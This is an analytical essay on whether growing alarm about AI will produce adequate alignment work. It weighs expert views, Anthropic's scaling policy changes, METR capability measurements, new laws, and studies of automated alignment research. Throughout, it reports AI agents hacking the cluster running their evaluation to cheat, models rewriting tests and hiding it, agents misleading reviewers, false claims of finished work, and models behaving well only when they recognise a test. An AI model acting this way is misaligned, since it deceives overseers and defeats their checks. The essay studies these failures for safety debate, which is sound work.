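Adam Gleave, another AI researcher, gave about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view implied, in which any design not based on mathematical principles would be unsafe. He thought most AI researchers were ignoring safety because it seemed too early to work on it, and that they would start once that changed.

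Robin Hanson wanted to save most resources until there was a concrete design to study. He expected that to take a very long time, perhaps centuries, because he saw intelligence as a large collection of narrow tools that people would have to discover one by one. He also worried that thousands of enthusiasts would predict doom more confidently than the researchers did, and that the public would stop listening when it didn't happen. His forecast of centuries now looks poor. Developers already have concrete systems to study, so by Hanson's own standard much of the reason for waiting has gone.

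Three of the four said what evidence would change their minds. Gleave would worry more if he saw an arms race, or proof that training can leave a system with goals of its own. Christiano was waiting to see whether a weaker system would attempt a treacherous turn that people survived. Shah thought historical studies of how people had handled new technologies might change his mind.

### Gradual in what sense

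Shah now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in December 2025, he still considers a sudden leap in ability unlikely, but he means that progress is smooth relative to its inputs, chiefly computing power and research labour. Once AI systems can do AI research, the labour could multiply quickly, and progress would then be very fast in calendar time.

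People need time to respond to each advance in AI, however small the advance is. Suppose developers will build ten more generations of AI before one is dangerous, each a modest improvement on the last. If that takes ten years, people have a year to study each generation. If it takes ten months, they have a month, and a legislature might not meet between one generation and the next.

Shah thinks the same AI systems could speed up technical research. He is less hopeful about governance, because it takes different skills and he doubts that most governments will want to use AI to work faster. Agreeing on action could therefore take about as long as it does now while everything else accelerates. However, according to his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Shah thinks the first automated researchers will be expensive and inefficient, so progress would take years rather than months to explode.

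Christiano has become much more worried about the speed of AI progress. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within several months or several years. He thought the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

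Two months later he gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year. He thought a sustained acceleration was about two-thirds likely, up from one-half in September, though he had low confidence in the data.

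His change of mind began before 2026. Fortune (2023) quotes him as giving "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. His three estimates are about different things, so they don't form a trend. The first was about the value of the whole future, the second about what follows human-level AI, and the latest about the next three years.

People can partly measure whether progress is gradual. If each new model performed about as well as its computing power and research effort predicted, that would support the first premise. A model that performed far better than predicted would count against it. Even if the premise is true, it would give little comfort if the time between models became shorter than the time people need to investigate a failure. Recent evidence points more towards shorter intervals than towards a single leap.

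### Slow adoption in place of slow progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a version of the argument that does not depend on gradual progress in the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. They think that most harm comes from use, and that use spreads over decades even when invention is fast.

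Factory owners gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because they had to redesign their factories around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of trials on gradually harder roads, because developers could not safely learn any faster.

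On this view, slow adoption also lets people test each system. A robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system an important job. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect AI to get better at detecting deception as well as at deceiving.

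They also expect regulation to stop companies from competing by cutting corners, as it has in other industries. One of their examples is American steamboats, though an effective law came only after decades of rising deaths.

The main difficulty is that an AI system can do harm before society adopts it. Shah thinks a misaligned model could more easily cause trouble inside the company that made it, where it has wide permissions, than among the public. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a similar incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation, in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

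Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and the economy but not to misuse, because an attacker does not need to wait for organisations to change. Protection from misuse has to come from resilience, for example by finding software flaws early or screening orders for dangerous biological material. They call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's assessment of how well prepared people are for catastrophic risks, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*: "We have work to do but we're on track."

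Their view yields testable predictions. They propose watching how fast AI spreads in high-stakes work, since very rapid adoption could leave regulators too little time. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If an AI persuaded people to give a small bonus to charity, that would be weak evidence against the prediction about persuasion, since people often donate willingly.

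Narayanan and Kapoor treat the danger of catastrophic misalignment as a factual question. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment may be similar, in that the true risk could be zero and research could help establish what it is. They reject attempts to put a probability on it in the meantime, because there are no comparable past cases and no precise model. Pessimists could accept the comparison and still want precautions until the research is done.

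### Early signs

In 2019 Shah could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people. He strongly expected that some weaker system would try to deceive people first. He thought developers would notice that the system had withheld information and investigate why.

Shah qualified his view in 2025, saying that because a treacherous turn is possible, safety methods that work on systems too weak to take control must also work on systems strong enough to do so. He thinks researchers can make progress in advance on the underlying difficulties, such as how to supervise a system that reasons better than its supervisors.

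Unlike many optimists, he takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because they are not yet capable enough to pose the problems that first worried him. He also thinks a model's tendency to misbehave can change much more between versions than its abilities do, because small adjustments late in training can have large effects. Abilities could therefore improve smoothly while behaviour suddenly got worse, so the second premise does not follow from the first.

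A reader of the transcript asked why Shah was not more alarmed, if success with present systems proves so little about later ones. This is partly because he sees gaps in the arguments for catastrophe. Developers reward AI systems for what they achieve over a week or a month at most, so he expects them to learn to pursue short-term rewards. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. He cannot rule out that short-term deception will develop into something more ambitious, so he considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but not the most likely result.

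He also expects people to be able to read much of AI systems' reasoning for another four or five years. A transformer passes information forward through a fixed number of layers, and a later layer can send information back to an earlier one only through the words the model writes. The model must therefore use its written notes as memory during a long chain of reasoning. Developers have a financial reason to keep this design, because their chips work best when they do many calculations at once. But the notes may leave things out, so finding no sign of deception in them does not prove that a model is honest.

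The attack on Hugging Face supports the second premise in one respect, because a dangerous tendency appeared while people could still recover. The agents were cheating to get a high score. Christiano thinks they followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would, except that they did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says this and similar incidents caused "very small-scale harms", but that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might do irreversible damage.

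But incidents that people have caught cannot show how many they have missed. Researchers could learn more by deliberately training hidden faults into models and counting how many an independent team finds. A high success rate, including with the most capable models, would support the second premise, while a rate that fell as models improved would count heavily against it. The disagreement is factual, but no experiment on a weaker system can fully settle how a stronger one will behave.

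### Who is expected to act

The third premise sounds almost too obvious to dispute, since extinction would be as bad for AI developers as for everyone else. Shah used it to argue that competition is less dangerous than people fear. A developer who hurries gains a little power and slightly raises the chance of killing everyone, including itself. If G is the gain, e the added chance of disaster and C its cost, hurrying makes sense only when

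G > eC

When C is enormous, even a tiny e should be enough to stop a self-interested developer. But developers act on their own estimates of e, and one who believes it is zero sees no reason to slow down. Shah said in 2019 that he would worry more if people still disagreed about the risk once powerful AI existed, or if a small lead could bring a decisive advantage.

People still disagree, and in 2025 Shah called this disagreement by far the biggest obstacle to a worldwide pause. He thought overcoming it would take good scientific evidence. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in AI's abilities, such as the release of GPT-4. This is encouraging because it means experts respond to what they see. But it also means that concern tends to follow advances in capability, and safety work may need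 to come before them.

Even people who agree about the danger may leave it to someone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe this in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They often meet policymakers in Washington who think AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will solve the problem. They cite Sundar Pichai's hope that humanity will rally as an example of the industry view. Politicians who talk of winning a race to superintelligence assume that engineers will solve alignment, since nobody can win that race otherwise.

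Everyone involved can want a good outcome and still do too little, like the bystanders in the seizure experiment. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal so far, but researchers could easily test it by asking engineers and officials which safety tasks they consider their own, then looking for tasks that neither group named.

Part of the disagreement over the third premise is about values. Two people who both want to avoid a misaligned system could agree that a new model carried a 1% chance of disaster and still disagree about whether its medical benefits justified the risk.

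### Repairs and patches

Shah identified the most likely source of disagreement as how AI researchers would respond to a failure. He expected them to correct the cause, while pessimists expected them to hide the symptom and release the system again. He did not know why the two sides' intuitions differed. His main example was fairness, which researchers studied extensively after someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers respond to a visible problem, but not that their research fixes it.

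Soares gave a less encouraging example in an interview with the magazine Persuasion. Programmers had asked AI systems to make software pass its tests, and the systems altered the tests instead. Some users reported that a system admitted the mistake when they complained, then did it again and concealed it. Christiano likewise said in his lectures that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. AI developers cannot correct this behaviour by finding a faulty line of code, as an engineer can in an ordinary program.

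Two tests can distinguish a repair from a patch. A repair should still work in situations that developers did not use when they made it, and the problem should not return in the next, more capable model. If the fixes for most known failures passed both tests, that would be good evidence for the fourth premise. If the same failure kept returning in a subtler form, that would count against it. This is another factual disagreement, and developers have most of the data needed to settle it.

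Even a fix that works may not make it into a product. Shah told Wiblin that his team has plenty of ideas and that getting them into a product is harder. Google's Gemini has to follow instructions, respond quickly, work in many languages and meet perhaps a hundred requirements in all, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with any of the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, though it can adjust the filters around a model more quickly than the model itself. Shah advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. The companies do care, but they are busy, and anyone with a proposal has to show that it won't break something else.

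Researchers also change their minds about what would help. Two or three years before the interview, many wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could assist with alignment research. Shah said that opinion had since shifted towards removing such writing from the training data, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. If developers had adopted the first idea everywhere, they would now be trying to undo it.

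### The comparison with Apollo

Another objection, made by one pessimist, is that AI developers do not behave like people who solve hard problems. The engineers who sent astronauts to the moon worked out minute details, ran many simulations and planned for remote possibilities. Cryptographers spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. The pessimist sees nothing similar in AI, where investment in capabilities is more than a hundred times investment in safety and the leading companies plan to have AI solve alignment. The pessimist argues that this plan would work only by luck, and puts the chance of extinction on the current course at 25% or more.

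The same critic objects to optimists' common argument that developers will have to solve alignment by trial and error because nobody could solve it at the first attempt. Trial and error may not work either, since the problem may not have an easy solution.

Optimists can answer parts of the critic's argument. Apollo is a famous success that the critic picked in hindsight, and it had a fatal fire. Other successes, such as penicillin and safer steamboats, looked much less orderly. The critic cites the response to COVID-19 as a failure, but that response also produced the vaccines.

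How much care is enough also depends on how hard the problem is, which the two sides dispute. Gleave could have accepted every complaint about the companies and still expected a good outcome, because he thought there was only a 10% chance that ordinary engineering would fail. A hundred-to-one ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending doesn't establish that safety is underfunded, because a hundredth of a very large budget might be enough.

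Optimists can add that conduct will improve as the danger becomes clearer, the correction Stefan Schubert recommended for sleepwalk bias. This argument requires enough time between clear evidence and disaster, so it is no stronger than the first two premises.

The objection that the companies' plans lack a positive case is harder to answer. In June 2026 Tom Reed interviewed the founder of Resolution, a new research nonprofit, who thought the plans could work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. Shah's approach does not require such an argument yet. His team tries to prepare for problems it expects in the next three months to five years, and if it were not ready, the options would include slowing down, pausing or going to governments. This could work if the forecasts are good and the company is willing to stop when they are bad. Shah's team can recommend against releasing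 a model, but executives such as Pichai make the final decision.

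## What growing concern about AI has produced so far

Concern about advanced AI has grown since 2023, when the heads of the leading companies signed a statement on extinction risk. If urgency produces solutions, that concern should by now have led to more research, firmer commitments, new laws and working fixes. It has produced some of each. Whether they are enough depends partly on how fast AI is improving.

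### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled roughly every seven months, according to METR (2026). In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

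These figures are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace a colleague for three days, but horizons are clearly getting longer, and the time available to respond appears to be shrinking.

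### Staff and money

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best public count of safety researchers, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 did policy and other non-technical work, up from 100. The count is more than a year old and probably misses academics whose employers don't describe their work as AI safety.

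People did start working on the problem, as the urgency thesis predicts. But the technical field took three years to double its staff, ten times METR's latest doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. Staff numbers and task lengths measure different things, and nobody knows how many researchers alignment needs, but the field can't keep pace with AI by hiring alone.

Spending is harder to compare, because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. The pessimist who contrasted them with the Apollo engineers estimated that spending on capabilities was more than a hundred times spending on safety. Government funding for alignment is small. The UK's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. That year, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made roughly $400 billion of capital investments, much of it in data centres. This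 comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since data centres mostly serve customers and the companies also fund their own safety teams.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a new team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use many copies of it to do the remaining work.

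Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never provided the share of computing power it had promised.

The team had lasted ten months. It published some research, including a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI continued alignment work in other groups. But the team was the most prominent attempt by an AI company to set aside resources for alignment before they were needed, and it depended on executives who could use the same computers for products. Anthony Downs observed that government agencies founded during an alarm usually outlive it, though a team inside a company has much less protection.

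Superalignment's four years would have ended in July 2027. OpenAI now hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to bind itself in advance. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Katja Grace had recommended a similar approach, writing a cautious rule long before the emergency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

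Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, replaced the commitment. Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now commits to delay in only two situations:

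- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument themselves. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

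Neither applies to a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the case that worries people most. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But it can also decide not to, and it will face that decision when it has the most to lose by pausing.

The new policy did add requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and set public safety goals, though the company does not treat the goals as firm commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets the loss of hard limits but thinks dropping a promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it later. Rohin Shah doubts that companies should make firm commitments, because researchers keep changing their minds about what is safest. He would rather have experts oversee the companies. His objection is reasonable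 when a company promises to use a particular technique, but less reasonable when it promises to stop if no technique is good enough.

The policy soon met a hard case. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold, and it let METR spend 11 weeks checking. METR reported on 5 November that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

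Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line already. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could show others how to go faster.

Crossing the line would require Anthropic to take further precautions, such as logging all its critical development work and having AI search the logs for signs of trouble, but would not by itself require the company to slow down. Anthropic's commitment to pause was firmest when the danger seemed distant and weakened as the danger came closer, the opposite of what the urgency thesis would predict.

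Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for all leading developers to slow down voluntarily, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. If the companies could verify one another's precautions, Anthropic would lose much of its reason for not stopping alone. Shared alarm has produced a willingness to coordinate that hardly existed in 2023, though it is far easier for a company to express that willingness than to slow down.

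### New laws

California's governor vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one the following year. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties these laws impose. The last row of the table comes from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

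| Law | Main duties for developers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
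| European Union, high-risk rules in the AI Act | Manage risks and keep people in charge of AI used in areas such as hiring and credit | December 2027 and August 2028 |

An amendment postponed the European rules, which were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. These rules mostly concern everyday uses of AI, so the delay is weaker evidence about the response to catastrophic risk than it seems. Separate European duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025.

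The American laws came quickly by historical standards. California's took effect just over three years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas Congress took decades to regulate steamboat boilers effectively. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. But the laws mainly make companies disclose what they are doing, and the penalties are light. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

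Illinois passed its law in July 2026, about 18 months before the audits begin. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would double five times in that period, making it 32 times as long. The trend may not last, but if lawmakers allow an ordinary amount of time for compliance, auditors may face very different systems from the ones the lawmakers had in mind.

### The hope that AI will supply the missing research time

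Hiring more researchers can't shorten serial work, but AI systems that worked 12 times as fast as people could in principle finish ten years of it in ten months. The hope of such a speedup motivated the Superalignment team. Using AI to speed up safety research now seems to be AI companies' main plan for aligning AI, according to *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026).

AI can already solve some hard mathematical problems that are precisely stated. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes this proof and a second result, that randomness gives no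 extra power to computers with very little memory. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

AI found a method that specialists had spent over two decades looking for, so a problem's lack of precedent doesn't rule out AI solving it. This weakens one argument for expecting that urgency won't be enough to solve novel problems. But mathematicians didn't have to trust the AI, because OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

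In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call such work "crisp", because experts can agree on whether it is right. They call work "fuzzy" when it has no clear standard of success. People can judge some fuzzy work reliably, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Their judgement of other fuzzy work is systematically wrong, as when nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. The researchers argue that a good deal of alignment research is of the second kind.

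### Automated researchers on ten known failures

Some alignment work is well defined enough to automate today. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests.

For each fault, five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. A second AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see the results before trying again, and they repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

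The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% on a test would close half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests by taking the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n results. If a method closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.33 but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore needed a method that improved the model's results on every test. It also lost credit if the method significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

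The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also helped on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. People proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

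The contest wasn't quite even, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This result is more telling, because it suggests that current models may not need an expert to guide them on this kind of work.

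In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It created about 2,400 training examples, which raised Opus 4.8's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. In this trial one model helped to align its successor, which is the situation that matters most in the long run, though the two were close in ability.

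The agents tended to converge on one approach, as researchers in crowded fields do. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own answers after filtering out the flattering ones, which is close to an approach in an influential earlier paper. If that approach were wrong, running more copies of the agents would add little. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing.

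Chen and colleagues give reasons this success may not extend to harder problems. Agents can't work on a fault that nobody has learned to measure, and some dangerous faults may be too rare in today's models for anyone to have built a test. Faults that appear only after days of independent work would take days to observe, so the agents could no longer try hundreds of ideas. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability comes sooner. An agent that pursued high scores more strongly than these did might also tamper with the scoring.

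### Choosing what to work on

A research programme also needs someone to decide which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can do this for safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then asked AI models to choose between the proposals in 92 pairs where the researchers had strongly preferred one. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

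With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but the results showed no sign of the rapid improvement that METR sees elsewhere. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which projects would succeed.

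*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used a different method and found a much more favourable result. Each model received a fixed research problem, designed an experiment, and used the result to design the next, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert while using less than half as much computing power on experiments run one after another. This was a 2.3-fold advantage, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. AI may therefore already shorten serial work in this respect.

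The two tests are compatible. Sherburn's models got a score after each experiment and could correct themselves, while those in TASTE had to judge a project before anyone had tried it. Other studies point the same way:

- Agents in *rTaste* (2026) proposed cheap experiments to follow up new papers. The ones they picked as their best were no better, as far as the study could tell, than the ones they had written first.
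- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models found the same broad topics but seldom the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked them down most on their chances of success.
- In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team led from Princeton gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with over half of one budget unspent.

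The Princeton study is the most realistic of these, but it covers only two papers. Their authors knew that an AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach.

For now, this suggests a division of labour in which people choose the problems and build the tests, and AI searches for solutions. This arrangement could greatly speed up alignment if choosing problems is a small part of the work. But if researchers still don't know what to measure, as Shah feared when he called alignment a messy problem, they will remain the bottleneck.

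### Whether a fix extends to new situations

Developers also need their fixes to work in situations the model wasn't trained on. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that some fixes do. They trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. When they trained the model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but it did no better in separate audits.

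Training on advice looks more like a repair than a patch, because it carried over to situations quite unlike the training. This is encouraging for iterative safety research, since researchers noticed a difference that a single test would have missed. But seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Good generalisation still seems to be the exception, even at Anthropic, which has some of the best-funded alignment researchers in the world.

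### The case for and against relying on AI

Shah expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research. In his view, alignment researchers mostly look at what is going wrong with current models, forecast what will go wrong with the next few, and run ordinary machine-learning experiments to fix it. Capabilities researchers work much the same way, so AI that helps one group should help the other. He accepts that the two kinds of research differ today but expects the differences to be small by the time AI can do research on its own. He told Wiblin there is little point in preparing for that now, because nobody knows what such systems will be like.

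The results of Chen and colleagues support his argument for faults that can be measured. The argument also assumes that companies will devote computing power to safety, and the Superalignment team's experience is a reason to doubt that they will. If alignment and capability research both became ten times as fast, alignment research that started behind would still be behind, and people would have less time to notice.

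The critic who made the comparison with Apollo has a more basic objection, that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are relying on an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty, when failure could kill everyone. They may not be able to tell whether the plan is working, and this gets harder as they hand over more of the research. Even if the problem is easy, the last step could go wrong. Inventors had worked with steam pumps for decades when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, but pumps had never needed brakes. He allegedly drove the vehicle into a wall.

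Part of that objection applies to any research, since people often try new methods on problems of unknown difficulty. The worry that people couldn't tell whether the approach works is stronger. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could happen even if no AI system tries to sabotage anything. They imagine each generation of AI helping to show that the next is safe. People would combine all the evidence into an estimate of the risk and release the new model if the estimate was low enough.

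Evidence that looks overwhelming can be weak if it shares a flaw. Suppose a misaligned model would pass each of five safety tests by luck 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all five with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them. The chance that it passes everything is then

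0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.1003

or about 1 in 10. A hundred more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it. Automated researchers could produce those hundred tests very cheaply, and Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of one model to make more closely related mistakes than a group of people would.

They also expect the mistakes to be harder to spot because, like John Wentworth, they think that training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Some will be errors no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models already misreport their work under pressure. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

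Science usually corrects its mistakes eventually, but an overconfident safety estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to learn how to train AI to do fuzzy work reliably, either by practising on easier tasks or by breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. They think neither approach is ready, but they don't conclude that automated alignment must fail. Shah is probably right that AI will speed up much of alignment research, but his argument gives less reason to think that people will know when the research is finished.

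### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

Computer security gives early evidence about the last step, adoption. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts, once in little more than five hours and for about $50. The institute tested it without the public version's safeguards. Britain's cybersecurity agency then told organisations to take outdated systems offline. One of its officials said the agency was repeating existing advice with new urgency.

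AI can also find software flaws for defenders to repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

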